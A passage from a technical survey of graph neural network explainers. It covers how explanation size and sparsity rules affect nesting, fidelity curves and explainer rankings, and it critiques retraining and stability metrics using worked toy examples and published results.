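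Rezaei and colleagues ran a separate SubgraphX search for each size. On their synthetic graphs with an attached ring or house, some nodes selected at a retained fraction of 0.3 were missing at 0.7. They noticed this in example drawings, so it isn't clear how common it is. They attribute it to the search exploring different candidate subgraphs each time, and recommend SubgraphX for small graphs, which have fewer candidates.

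A limited search could well be the reason. Rezaei and colleagues used 10 iterations, each ending at one subgraph, so the chosen subgraph was the best of at most ten candidates, and each candidate's score had some sampling error.

Requiring explanations to be connected can also break nesting, even when edges don't interact. In a chain of five edges that contribute 5, 0, 0, 4 and 4, the best single edge is the first, but the best connected pair is the last two, so the first edge is dropped when the size grows from one to two.

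An explainer can rescore the edges at each step and still produce nested selections if it only removes edges from its previous selection. Suppose we repeatedly delete whichever edge of the three-edge model lowers the output least. The first deletion is a or b, since removing either one leaves the output unchanged. If we delete a, then c goes next, because deleting c lowers the output by 0.4 and deleting b would now lower it by 1.0. The selections {b, c} and {b} are nested, and each preserves as much of the output as any set of its size. The ordinary occlusion ranking puts c first, so keeping only its top edge preserves an output of only 0.4.

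### Changing the size penalty

Ying and colleagues define a GNNExplainer explanation with a hard limit on its size, but in practice they rely on a size penalty and a threshold. A user can get a smaller explanation by raising either one. Raising the threshold on a finished mask only removes edges, so the smaller explanation is nested within the larger one. Raising the penalty means fitting a new mask, which can favour different edges.

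An edge kept at a small size can drop out at a larger size even if the optimisation is perfect. Suppose the output is $\max(1.2ab,\ 0.8c)$, where each variable is 1 if its edge is kept and 0 if not. With a penalty of 0.5 per edge, the best choice is {c}, which scores 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 against 0.2 for {a, b}. With a penalty of 0.1, the best choice is {a, b}, which leaves out c and scores 1.0 against 0.7 for {c}.

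Random starting weights can also cause an edge kept at a small size to drop out at a larger one. In the simplified version of GNNExplainer described earlier, a penalty of 0.2 keeps c and splits a weight of 1 between a and b, while a penalty of 0.5 drops c. With a threshold of 0.5, the lower-penalty fit selects c and either a or b, and the higher-penalty fit selects only a or b. If each fit starts from its own random weights, the two fits choose differently between a and b half the time. The smaller set might then be {b} and the larger one {a, c}.

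Comparing two penalties therefore requires knowing how much the selection changes when only the random start changes. *Faithful and Consistent Graph Neural Network Explanations with Rationale Alignment* (2023) reports this for Tree-Grid, a synthetic dataset of trees with small grids attached. The average structural Hamming distance between two runs' top six edges was 4.39 for GNNExplainer and 1.38 for PGExplainer. By the formula given earlier, two runs shared about 3.8 of the six edges for GNNExplainer and 5.3 for PGExplainer. If two of GNNExplainer's six edges change under a new penalty on similar data, the random start alone could be the cause.

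With PGExplainer, the edges kept at a small size stay in at a larger size as long as the user keeps the same trained explainer and changes only the cutoff for edge scores. Changing the penalty requires retraining the explainer, which can change the edge rankings for every graph because one network scores them all.

### LIME and explanations with a fixed budget

LIME's Python package offers several ways of choosing the K features in an explanation. Forward selection repeatedly adds the feature that most improves the fit. The "highest weights" mode fits a linear model to all the features once and keeps the K features with the largest weights. With either method, the features chosen for a small K are also chosen for a larger K, as long as the random sample of altered inputs stays the same.

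As the lasso mode gradually relaxes a penalty on the coefficients, more features enter the model. A feature that has entered can later drop out, mainly when features are correlated, so a larger selection doesn't always include every feature from a smaller one.

LIME's default mode uses forward selection for up to six features and highest-weights selection for more. A user who goes from six features to seven therefore switches methods without being told, and some of the six may disappear. Because LIME refits its coefficients for each number of features, the order can change even when the larger selection contains all of the smaller one.

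Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) treat the budget as part of the problem. They look for the linear explanation with at most k non-zero weights that best matches the model on $m$ random variations $z_i$ of the input $x$:

$$\min_w\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(w\cdot z_i - f(z_i)\big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot x = f(x),\ \ \|w\|_0 \le k$$

This leaves out a constant factor. The first condition makes the explanation reproduce the model's output on $x$ exactly, and $\|w\|_0$ is the number of non-zero weights. Koriche and colleagues solve the problem exactly with mixed-integer programming, or approximately with an algorithm that repeatedly improves the weights and then sets all but $k$ of them to zero.

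The formula doesn't require the solution for k = 3 to contain the solution for k = 2. Statisticians call this problem best-subset regression. For example, suppose a score is the sum of an applicant's checking and savings balances, and the data also has a column with that total rounded to the nearest thousand. The best single column for predicting the score is the rounded total, but the best pair is the two exact balances, because together they determine the score and the rounded total adds nothing.

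That example depends on correlated columns. Koriche and colleagues change each feature independently when they generate random inputs, so strong correlations should be rare and their selections should be nested more often than in ordinary regression.

### Measuring whether selections are nested

Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations*, measured directly whether smaller explanations nest inside larger ones. Their method, TGT, explains how two groups of points differ, rather than why a model made a single prediction. It finds a change in a few features that would move one group onto the other. They tune its size penalty separately for each k, and point out that it would be undesirable if the two-feature explanation used features A and B but the one-feature explanation used C.

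Their score compares a smaller explanation $e_1$ with a larger one $e_2$:

$$\text{similarity}(e_1,e_2)=\frac{\sum_i |e_1[i]|\ \mathbb{1}\big[e_2[i]\neq 0\big]}{\sum_i |e_1[i]|}$$

This score is the share of the smaller explanation's total weight that lies on features the larger one also uses. It is 1 when the larger explanation includes every feature in the smaller one, and 0 when they share no features, as with {c} and {a, b}. If the smaller explanation has two features with weights of 3 and 1, and the larger one lacks the second, the score is 0.75.

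TGT's selections were mostly nested. Plumb and colleagues compared TGT with a simple baseline that takes the difference between the two groups' averages and keeps the k largest entries. The baseline always gets a perfect nesting score of 1, because its selections all come from a single ranking. But TGT explained the groups at least as well across the sizes tested, and usually better, so perfect nesting is not evidence that an explanation is good. On a dataset of gene activity in single cells, for example, the baseline's 250-feature explanation no longer reliably moved one group onto the other, while TGT's did much better.

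The similarity score also has a chance level of $k_2/n$, which is the share of the smaller explanation's weight that the larger one would cover on average if its $k_2$ features were chosen at random from all $n$. Iris, one of the datasets, has only four features, so any comparison with a four-feature explanation gives 1 automatically.

### Three ways to shrink a mask

The three rules in GraphFramEx (a fixed fraction, a threshold and a fixed number) all cut a finished mask, so each gives nested selections within one graph. They differ in how they treat graphs of different sizes, as a molecule with 10 bonds and a protein with 1,000 edges show:

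| Rule | Molecule | Protein | What determines the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained fraction of 0.3 | up to 3 | up to 300 | the graph |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 1,000 | the explainer's scores |
| k = 10 | up to 10 | up to 10 | the user |

The fraction is an upper limit because some explainers give most edges a score of zero. If an explainer gives non-zero scores to only 50 of the protein's edges, Amara and colleagues accept those 50 as the explanation, even though the limit is 300. Two explanations at the same nominal sparsity can therefore differ in size.

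If one explainer keeps 50 edges above a threshold and another keeps 5, a difference in fidelity may only reflect the difference in size.

Keeping a fixed number of edges avoids this. Amara and colleagues tested sizes from 1 to 100 edges and consider 10 a reasonable size for a human reader. But with k = 10, the explanation can include the entire molecule, which guarantees a perfect fidelity−, but only 1% of the protein. An average over both graphs would mix sparsities of 0 and 0.99. A fixed number suits their experiments, which explain single nodes in large networks, better than it suits a collection of small molecules.

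### Choosing a size for each graph

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EiG-Search*, argue that no single number or fraction of edges can suit a whole dataset. Their example is a model that checks whether a molecule contains at least one nitro group. Nitrobenzene has one such group and p-dinitrobenzene has two. Leaving out hydrogens, the nitrogen–oxygen bonds make up 2 of 9 bonds in nitrobenzene and 4 of 12 in p-dinitrobenzene, so both the right number and the right fraction differ between the two molecules.

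This argument assumes that the explanation must be necessary as well as sufficient. Otherwise, the two bonds of a single group would be enough to explain either molecule.

EiG-Search first ranks the edges. It sets each edge's weight to zero, measures the change in the output and divides it by the size of the change in the graph. In an unweighted graph, that divisor is the same for every edge, so the ranking is the same as for occlusion. EiG-Search then tries keeping different numbers of top-ranked edges and chooses the number that gives the highest fidelity+ minus fidelity−. For a graph with 30 edges, this means comparing at most 30 subsets instead of over a billion. On a mutagenicity dataset, EiG-Search took 0.14 seconds per molecule, compared with 420 seconds for SubgraphX.

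The output on the full graph cancels out of the score:

$$\text{fidelity+} - \text{fidelity-} = \big[f(G)-f(G\setminus S)\big]-\big[f(G)-f(S)\big] = f(S)-f(G\setminus S)$$

EiG-Search cuts off its edge ranking where the model's output on the explanation alone is highest relative to its output on the rest of the graph alone. This score doesn't penalize size, so if every edge raised the output by a fixed amount, each extra edge would improve the score, and the "optimal" explanation would be the largest one allowed. In the published algorithm, that is every edge except the lowest-ranked one.

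Lu and colleagues reply, in effect, that a larger set of edges isn't always better, because some edges support the other class. If carbon rings are evidence against the predicted class, removing part of a ring along with the nitro groups can raise the prediction again. This lets the search stop at a sensible size, but only when the graph contains edges that count against the prediction.

The search also can't find a good set unless it consists of the top edges in the ranking. In the three-edge model, c ranks first, and a and b tie for second. The algorithm tries only size 2 and returns {a, c} or {b, c}, each of which scores 0.4, while {a, b} would score 0.6.

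Lu and colleagues added the same search to five other explainers, including GNNExplainer and integrated gradients, and the results improved consistently. This is weak evidence for the chosen sizes, because the search picks the cut that scores highest on the same measure they used to judge the results.

### When the explanation is explained again

Tai and colleagues studied why self-interpretable networks, which have built-in explanations, often select different edges when they receive their own explanation as input. Their work does not cover post-hoc explainers.

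The network first gives each edge a score between 0 and 1. It then receives the same graph with each edge weighted by its score, and scores the edges again. An edge's two scores can differ even though the network hasn't changed, and the direct cause is message passing. The network computes an edge's score from the vectors of the two nodes it joins, and those vectors depend on messages from the surrounding edges. Many of those messages are weaker the second time, which can change the score.

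That doesn't explain why only some scores change. On synthetic graphs where the correct explanation is known, the important edges mostly kept their scores, while the scores of some unimportant edges changed. Tai and colleagues suggest that the network learns a stable signal for some edges, either "important" or "unimportant", and that the scores of the remaining edges depend on their surroundings.

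They tested this idea by checking whether an edge's score changes more when its neighbours' scores change more. With a weak size penalty, this was true mainly of unimportant edges. As the penalty grew, it became true of important edges too, and at the strongest setting the network's accuracy fell to 81%, from 95–97% under weaker penalties. They think a very tight size budget leaves too little total score to give every important edge a stable signal. The results fit the hypothesis, but they come from one type of network on one synthetic dataset, and nobody can observe the proposed signals directly.

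Their correction, Self-Denoising, lowers the score of any edge whose score changed:

$$\tilde m = \max\big(0,\ (1-\eta\,|m^{(1)}-m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $m^{(1)}$ and $m^{(2)}$ are the first and second scores, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose an important edge scores 0.7 both times, while an unimportant one scores 0.8 and then 0.4. With $\eta = 1$, the important edge stays at 0.7 and the other falls to 0.48, which reverses their order in the ranking. Any $\eta$ above about 0.31 also reverses it. If $\eta$ is too high, the correction also removes useful edges, so Tai and colleagues choose $\eta$ based on how accurately the network predicts from the corrected explanation after briefly retraining its final classifier.

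They tried the correction on four networks and four datasets. In all 16 combinations it improved the AUC, the probability that a random important edge outranks a random unimportant one. The largest gain was from 83.5% to 87.4%, but many gains were under one percentage point because the networks already scored close to 100%. The correction added 4–6% to the computing time, compared with about 400% for a method that trains five networks and looks for edges on which they disagree.

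Fidelity− didn't always improve. For the network mentioned earlier that kept almost the whole molecule, the average edge score fell from 88.7% to 74.2%, while fidelity− rose from 0.37% to 1.22%. Some of that rise is probably just because the explanation is smaller.

Post-hoc scores can also depend on which other edges are present. In the three-edge model, occlusion scores edge a at 0 and edge c at 0.4. If we keep only {a, c} and run occlusion again, a gets 1.0 and c still gets 0.4, so their order reverses. Both sets of scores are exact, and the order changes because b can replace a only in the full graph.

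## Why does the best explainer change with the fraction kept?

The best explainer can change with the fraction kept because a ranking can be good at the top and poor further down, and because some edges matter more in combination than alone. To look for such changes, researchers cut each explainer's ranking at several sizes and plot the fidelity at each size against sparsity. If two explainers' curves cross, one is better for small explanations and the other for large ones.

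Two explainers' fidelity+ curves can cross even if their fidelity− curves don't, and vice versa. On each measure, the explainers' curves always meet at both ends, because every explainer selects the same edges when it keeps none or all of them.

### Two rankings of the three-edge model

The earlier model, $f = \min(1, a+b) + 0.4c$, outputs 1.4 on the full graph. The gradient ranks $c$ first and ties $a$ and $b$, so we break the tie in favor of $a$. Shapley values rank $a$ and $b$ ahead of $c$.

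| k | Ranking | Selection | Fall in output if removed | Output if only this is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gradient | {c} | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 1 | Shapley | {a} | 0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | Gradient | {c, a} | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | Shapley | {a, b} | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When the selection is removed, the gradient ranking is better at k = 1 and the Shapley ranking is better at k = 2. When only the selection is kept, the Shapley ranking is better at k = 1 and the gradient ranking is better at k = 2. This happens because a and b can replace each other, so removing one matters only if the other is removed too, and keeping both is no better than keeping one.

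Curves can also cross when edges don't interact. Ranking the edges by their contributions then gives the best possible curve at every size, but the curves of two faulty rankings can cross. Suppose four edges contribute 4, 3, 2 and 0. One ranking starts with the edges that contribute 4 and 0, and another starts with those that contribute 3 and 2. The first ranking leads by 4 to 3 at k = 1 but trails by 4 to 5 at k = 2.

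Crossings can also appear in the characterization score of Amara and colleagues:

$$\text{characterization} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\text{fidelity+}} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\text{fidelity-}}}$$

where the weights $w_+$ and $w_-$ add up to 1. To apply it to the three-edge model, we can divide all the outputs by 1.4. With equal weights, the gradient ranking then scores 0.29 at k = 1 and 0.44 at k = 2, and the Shapley ranking scores 0 and 0.71. The curves still cross, in the same direction as on the removal test, because a harmonic mean depends mostly on the lower of its two parts. But if sufficiency gets more than 84% of the weight, the gradient ranking leads at both sizes and the crossing disappears.

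### Measured curves

*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta, 2026) compares SubgraphX, which finds a connected subgraph by pruning the full graph, with a new explainer that grows one node by node. On BA-2Motif, a dataset of synthetic graphs with an attached ring or house, SubgraphX had the higher characterization score when the limit was 6 or 8 edges, and the new explainer had the higher score when it was 10 or 12. Every gap was more than three times the combined standard deviation between runs, which Verma and colleagues estimated from a few random seeds on 20 graphs.

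The new explainer's score jumped from about 0.50 at 8 edges to 0.92 at 10 in that 20-graph sample. The ring has five edges, but many graph libraries store each edge once per direction. If the limit counts both directions, the complete ring doesn't fit until the limit reaches 10, which would explain the jump.

Meanwhile, SubgraphX's score fell from 0.8 with a limit of 6 edges to 0.6 with a limit of 12. Verma and colleagues think SubgraphX stops pruning sooner when the limit is larger and leaves unimportant edges in. Their explainer can return fewer edges than the limit allows, so the two explanations may differ in size at a limit of 12. It also searches directly for a high characterization score, whereas SubgraphX searches for a high Shapley value.

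On the remaining three datasets, neither of these two explainers overtook the other. The new explainer led at every size on MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules, and on a protein dataset, though its lead on the proteins was within the noise. SubgraphX led at every size on BAMultiShapes, another synthetic dataset.

Some crossings are probably just noise. Verma and colleagues also ran GNNExplainer and PGExplainer on MUTAG, with these characterization scores:

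| Edges kept | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.218 | 0.234 |
| 8 | 0.256 | 0.256 |
| 10 | 0.285 | 0.278 |
| 12 | 0.322 | 0.331 |

The lead changes twice but is never more than 0.016. Verma and colleagues' own explainer varied by up to 0.017 between runs on the same dataset, and GNNExplainer also starts from random weights. The order didn't change on BA-2Motif, where PGExplainer scored at least about twice as high as GNNExplainer at every size.

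### Cases where the order stays the same

The best explainer never changed in the main experiments of *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). A temporal graph is a list of timestamped events, such as edits by Wikipedia users. The explainers kept 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10% of the events, and Liu and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions from all events and from the kept ones. This is a kind of fidelity−, so lower is better.

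They compared their own method, MemExplainer, with four others. TempME and TGNNExplainer are designed for temporal graphs, while GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are adapted from ordinary ones. These are the four baselines' average scores on the Wikipedia data:

| Events kept | TempME | PGExplainer | TGNNExplainer | GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.103 | 0.110 | 0.120 | 0.146 |
| 4% | 0.095 | 0.105 | 0.124 | 0.141 |
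| 6% | 0.090 | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.142 |
| 8% | 0.081 | 0.107 | 0.119 | 0.150 |
| 10% | 0.077 | 0.120 | 0.123 | 0.146 |

The explainers rank in the same order at all five sizes, but the standard deviations range from 0.15 to 0.34, far more than any gap between explainers. They probably describe the spread between individual predictions, in which case the averages are more precise than that. With about 290 independent predictions, the gap between TempME and GNNExplainer at 2% would be two standard errors above zero. The gap of 0.003 between PGExplainer and TGNNExplainer at 10% would need more than 50,000 predictions to reach the same threshold.

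On all seven datasets for which Liu and colleagues report these averages, MemExplainer came first and TempME second at all five sizes. The other three explainers changed places between sizes on three of the datasets, usually by small margins.

These results show that the ranking of explainers doesn't always change with the fraction kept, but they cover only a narrow range of fractions. Curves that keep their order from 2 to 10% could still cross at 30%. MemExplainer also has a built-in advantage at every fraction, because it chooses events by minimising an estimate of the same divergence that Liu and colleagues use to evaluate it.

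Koriche and colleagues found a similarly constant ranking on data other than graphs. Their two methods for sparse linear explanations had lower relevance error than LIME at every limit they set on the number of features. Relevance error is how much the model's output changes when the input is altered in ways that leave the explanation's score the same. Here too, the winning methods were built to reduce the error being compared. LIME sometimes did better on fidelity error, the gap between the explanation's output and the model's.

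### A benchmark at one size and a benchmark at many

GraphFramEx, the benchmark by Amara and colleagues, compares explainers at only one explanation size, ten edges. The explainers are applied to a model's predictions for single nodes on ten public datasets, including citation networks, Facebook pages and Wikipedia articles. The benchmark covers both the true and the predicted label, with weighted and unweighted explanations.

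Saliency, a plain gradient with respect to the node features, had the highest characterization score averaged over all of these settings and the best trade-off between that score and computing time. It was by far the best at finding necessary edges, but occlusion, Grad-CAM and PageRank were better at finding sufficient ones. Occlusion had the highest characterization score for explaining the predicted label with an unweighted subgraph, but it was about 10,000 times slower than saliency.

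PageRank ranks edges by how a random walk that keeps returning to the target node spreads through the graph, without using the model. It can still find ten edges that preserve the prediction, so a good sufficiency score (fidelity−) at this size is weak evidence that an explainer has found what the model relies on.

Necessity was harder to achieve than sufficiency. Most methods had a fidelity− close to 0, but only saliency, occlusion and a baseline that ranks edges by their distance from the target node reached a fidelity+ above 0.6 in any setting. A likely reason is that a node with many neighbours can lose ten edges and still get much the same messages from the rest. At ten edges, the characterization score therefore depends mostly on necessity, where saliency is strongest. At a size where necessity is easy to achieve, the score would depend more on sufficiency, and saliency might no longer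 rank first.

GraphFramEx can't test that because it never varies the explanation size. Amara and colleagues turn their results into a decision tree that recommends an explainer for each kind of user, and they label the tree as valid for ten edges.

The best explainer also changed between datasets at that one size. PageRank had the best characterization score on synthetic graphs, where saliency was among the least accurate at recovering the correct edges. On a graph of eBay transactions with 289,000 nodes, GNNExplainer was easily the best at explaining correctly detected frauds. On ordinary datasets, scores generally dropped when the network's prediction was wrong, and only saliency still explained the network's reasoning well. Comparing two sizes is therefore informative only if the dataset and the mix of correct and wrong predictions stay the same.

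In *GNNX-BENCH*, Kosan, Verma and colleagues (2023) cut each explainer's edge ranking at a series of sizes and measured sufficiency, which is one minus fidelity− in label form. No explainer was best on every dataset. RCExplainer did very well on MUTAG but poorly on a network of film collaborations and on sentences turned into graphs. Kosan and colleagues still recommend RCExplainer or GNNExplainer as a default, and point out that GNNExplainer fits each graph separately with a loss that directly rewards sufficiency.

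Larger explanations weren't always more sufficient. On MUTAG, PGExplainer's curve dropped at some sizes. Kosan and colleagues explain that the effect of a new edge depends on the edges already selected, so an explainer that estimates this effect wrongly can add an edge that lowers sufficiency. Such drops make the curves more likely to cross, because the best explainer's curve can fall below another that stays flat.

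### Graphs unlike the training data

Deleting edges can create graphs unlike the training data, and all of these curves depend on the model's output on such graphs. The average MUTAG molecule has about 20 bonds, so keeping 10% of them leaves two. If the network gives a high probability of mutagenicity to almost any two-bond fragment because it wasn't trained on any, almost every explanation of a mutagenic molecule will look sufficient at that size.

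Fidelity− produces its most unusual graphs when it keeps only a small explanation, and fidelity+ when it removes a large one, so the problem affects the two tests at opposite ends of the curve. Two explainers' curves could therefore cross because one explainer's fragments happen to look more like real graphs, and not because its ranking is better at that size.

One remedy is to train a new network on the reduced graphs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Hooker and colleagues introduced this idea for images in 2019, and found that the pixels with large gradients could change the output a lot when removed and yet be of little use for training a new network. Rezaei and colleagues adapted the idea to graphs with two tests:

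- Keep only the most important edges of every training graph, according to the explainer, and train a new network from scratch on what is left. High accuracy shows that the explainer found edges that predict the class.
- Keep only the *least* important edges and train another new network. High accuracy shows that the explainer missed edges that predict the class.

In both tests they measured accuracy on complete, unmodified graphs. Results for different sizes are therefore comparable, because the test graphs never change. Testing on complete graphs also prevents a kind of leak. An explainer may select edges in a different pattern for each class, and a network could learn to recognise that pattern instead of anything in the original graph. Complete graphs don't contain the pattern, so learning it doesn't improve accuracy on them.

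Rezaei and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer, SubgraphX and a random ranking with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the edges. Their main datasets were MUTAG, 600 enzymes, 2,000 Reddit discussions, BA-2Motif, and BA-3Motif, which they made by adding a third class to BA-2Motif, graphs with an attached triangle. Each network was either a GCN, which scales each message by the number of neighbours, or a GIN, which adds the messages without scaling them.

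For the GCN on BA-2Motif, PGExplainer's top-ranked edges covered both the ring and the house. Accuracy rose quickly as more of its top edges were kept and slowly as more of its bottom edges were kept, as it should for a good explainer. SubgraphX also did well. Grad-CAM's top edges covered only one of the two shapes. They were enough for high accuracy because a network that can recognise one shape can assign everything else to the other class. But Grad-CAM's bottom edges also gave high accuracy, because they contained the other shape.

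These results varied with the network and the dataset. With the GIN, Grad-CAM found both shapes and PGExplainer missed one. On BA-3Motif with the GCN, PGExplainer did no better than the random ranking. GNNExplainer was close to random in most settings.

An explainer that beat another at one retained fraction could also lose to it at a different one, so Rezaei and colleagues recommend choosing the fraction before comparing explainers. They also recommend matching the two tests so that the parts kept add up to the whole graph, such as the top 30% and the bottom 70%. An explainer is then better at 30% only if its top 30% gives higher accuracy and its bottom 70% gives lower accuracy. Some of the sharp changes were specific to SubgraphX, whose selections at different sizes aren't nested. Chance could also reverse an order on MUTAG, the smallest dataset. If a fifth of its 188 molecules were in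 the test set, a single molecule would change the accuracy by almost three percentage points.

### What retraining leaves open

Rezaei and colleagues treat only high accuracy as informative. Low accuracy could mean that the edges don't predict the class, that training failed, or that a network trained on fragments performs poorly on complete graphs. Yet their standard for a good explainer requires low accuracy on the bottom edges. Low accuracy there doesn't prove that the explainer found every predictive edge, although high accuracy does show that it missed some.

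A new network may also learn from edges that the original one never used. Suppose every mutagenic molecule in a dataset contains both a nitro group and a certain ring, and the original network uses only the nitro group. A correct explanation ranks the ring's bonds low. But a new network could learn to recognise the ring from those bonds, and the explainer would fail the test even though its ranking was correct.

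Kosan and colleagues removed the explanations from the graphs and trained new networks on what remained. The new networks often predicted about as well as the original, and the researchers conclude that the explainers capture only some of the signals in the data. Rezaei and colleagues trained a GCN and a GIN on edges from BA-2Motif that Grad-CAM had selected to explain a GIN. The two networks' accuracy differed widely, most of all when 30% of the edges were kept, and the researchers infer that the GCN can use features of those edges that the GIN can't. The result of a retraining test therefore depends on the network being trained as well as on the explainer.

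This helps explain why GNNExplainer's results are near random in this benchmark but good in the other two. GNNExplainer looks for edges that preserve one network's prediction on one graph. Edges that do this can still differ in kind from graph to graph, which would leave a new network with no consistent pattern to learn. The high accuracy with its bottom edges shows that GNNExplainer ranked some predictive edges low, but the original network may not have needed them.

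Results also depend on whether isolated nodes are kept. Removing edges can leave atoms with no bonds, and a network can still use their features. When Rezaei and colleagues kept such nodes, a network trained with very few bonds reached 65% accuracy on MUTAG and 85% on the enzymes. When they removed the nodes, accuracy fell to 17% on MUTAG and 65% on the enzymes. Much of the apparent success of small explanations had come from the list of atoms rather than the selected bonds. MUTAG has two classes, so 17% is worse than guessing and almost certainly reflects a failure of training. They recommend removing the isolated nodes, though this also makes the small graphs less like the full graphs used in the test.

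Retraining is expensive too. Four explainers, five sizes and two tests require 40 new networks for each dataset and design.

### Deleting fewer edges at a time

Robust fidelity, which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2024, keeps the original network and makes smaller changes to the graph. To test necessity, it deletes a random part of the explanation instead of all of it, and averages the fall in output over many random draws. To test sufficiency, it keeps the explanation and deletes only a random part of the other edges. The resulting graphs are closer to the original, so the network's outputs on them should be more reliable.

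But a smaller change to the graph can also change which explainer scores higher, even when the network behaves perfectly on every graph. Suppose we delete each selected edge of the three-edge model with probability $p$. At k = 2, the Shapley selection {a, b} lowers the output only if we delete both edges, so the average fall is $p^2$. The gradient selection {c, a} lowers it by 0.4 whenever we delete c, so the average fall is $0.4p$. With $p = 1$, which is ordinary fidelity+, the Shapley ranking scores 1.0 and the gradient ranking 0.4. With $p = 0.1$, the gradient ranking scores higher, 0.04 to 0.01.

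The better ranking changes at $p = 0.4$. Below that value, the gradient ranking is better at both sizes, and it is also better in the sufficiency test if we delete each of the other edges with probability $p$. The crossings from the start of this section disappear, although neither the model nor the rankings have changed. Deletion at a low rate rarely removes both members of a redundant pair, so, much like occlusion, it tends to miss the importance of those edges. A user who wants to know what happens when the whole explanation is removed still needs the ordinary test, or at least a high deletion rate.

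Verma and colleagues suggest another approach for future work: searching only among graphs that resemble real ones. This would avoid strange inputs, but the explainer could then select only realistic-looking pieces, even if the model relies on something else.

### Connected explanations

Which explainer is best can depend on whether explanations must be connected, and the effect varies with the size of the explanation. In p-dinitrobenzene, two nitro groups sit on opposite sides of a carbon ring. Suppose the model changes its prediction only when both groups are cut off from the ring. An edge ranking can do this with two bonds, the carbon–nitrogen bond on each side. A connected explanation that includes both bonds also needs three ring bonds to link them, so it has at least five.

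On fidelity+, an explainer that can select scattered bonds can therefore lead at sizes 2 to 4, and the connected explainer can catch up only at size 5. On fidelity−, requiring connected bonds may not hurt the score, because one nitro group may be enough for the prediction and its three bonds are already connected. A connected piece may even score better than three separate bonds, because messages can travel through it and it looks more like a molecule.

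Verma and colleagues compared explainers on BA-2Motif. At 12 edges, GNNExplainer scored 0.13, PGExplainer 0.31 and SubgraphX about 0.6. SubgraphX always returns a connected subgraph, but the top edges of the other two can be scattered. Verma and colleagues warn that this scattering lowers the scores of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, and that the results aren't a general ranking of the explainers. They don't measure how much of the gap the scattering causes. One way to find out would be to apply the same connectivity rule to all the explainers and score them again.

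### Averaging over sizes

Averaging over the whole curve avoids the need to choose one size, but we still have to choose which sizes to include. For the three-edge model, averaging the fall in output over k = 1 and k = 2 gives 0.4 for the gradient ranking and 0.5 for the Shapley ranking. If we instead keep 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of the edges and round the number of edges up, the sizes become 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3, and the averages become 0.80 for the gradient ranking and 0.76 for the Shapley ranking. The gradient ranking now has the higher average only because the rounding counts size 1 twice.

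An average over sizes can also hide a change in which explainer is better. On BA-2Motif, one version of Verma and colleagues' explainer averaged 0.68 over the four sizes. SubgraphX's score fell from 0.8 to 0.6, so its average must have been close to 0.7. The two averages are nearly equal, although the explainers' scores differed clearly at every size.

An average over different fractions kept may leave out the explanation size that matters to the user. Rezaei and colleagues' smallest explanations keep 10% of the edges, which is two bonds for a typical MUTAG molecule but about 50 edges for a typical Reddit discussion. Amara and colleagues consider ten edges readable, which would be half of the molecule but 2% of the discussion. An average from 10 to 90% therefore includes no explanation that short for the Reddit graphs.

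## How is the stability of a single explainer measured?

Researchers measure an explainer's stability by changing one thing, such as the size of the explanation, the random seed or the input, and recording how much the explanation or its fidelity changes. A good score alone is weak evidence that an explainer is useful, because each of these measures would give some worthless explainer a perfect score. Two measures of the same kind of stability can also disagree. For example, repeated runs of GNNExplainer look almost identical in a study that compares raw scores, but share only about 60% of their top six edges in another that compares the selected edges.

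### Changing the sparsity

Chen and colleagues measure stability across sparsity by how much fidelity varies. At each sparsity level $s_k$, they subtract fidelity− from fidelity+ to get a net fidelity $F(s_k)$. The stability score at that level is the gap between $F(s_k)$ and the average over all $u$ levels:

$$S(s_k) = \left|\frac{1}{u}\sum_{j=1}^{u}F(s_j) - F(s_k)\right|$$

Lower is better. Chen and colleagues use sparsities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and report the average gap.

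Suppose an explainer's net fidelities at these five levels are 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Their average is 0.7, so their gaps from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the average gap is 0.12. An explainer with a net fidelity of 0.2 at every level gets the best possible score, 0, although it is worse than the first explainer at all five levels.

If the edges affect the output, no explainer that returns explanations of the requested size can be perfectly stable over the whole range of sizes. Net fidelity equals the output on the explanation alone minus the output on the rest of the graph, as the discussion of EiG-Search showed. Say the output is 0.9 on the full graph and 0.5 on a graph without edges. Net fidelity is then −0.4 for an empty explanation and +0.4 for one that contains every edge, so it has to rise by 0.8 in between. A good explainer gets most of this rise from its first few edges,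 so its curve is flat from then on and it gets a good stability score. A bad explainer can get a good score too if its curve stays low at all five levels and rises only when the explanation contains nearly the whole graph.

Chen and colleagues compared SeeExplainer with six other explainers on ten datasets and two kinds of network. The other explainers' average gaps ranged from 0.0007 to 0.18, while SeeExplainer's never exceeded 0.000000012.

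A gap that small is rounding error, so SeeExplainer returned the same explanation at every level. It has no size setting because a built-in threshold determines what it keeps. Chen and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores to this and count it as an advantage. But then the score shows only that the user can't choose the size. Any explainer could get the same score by returning the same 30% of the edges whatever size the user requests.

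The missing size setting also makes the fidelity results harder to interpret. SeeExplainer came first in all 20 combinations of dataset and network, but the other explainers kept between 10% and 50% of the edges, while SeeExplainer kept whatever passed its threshold. Chen and colleagues don't report how much that was. Larger explanations often have a higher net fidelity, so part of SeeExplainer's lead may come from the size of its explanations.

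The stability scores of the other six explainers are more informative, because these explainers do change their selections. These are the results for a GIN on BZR, a dataset of molecules that may bind to a receptor in the brain:

| Explainer | Average gap | Average net fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 0.0043 | −2.1% |
| PGExplainer | 0.012 | 0.4% |
| DeepLIFT | 0.015 | 1.6% |
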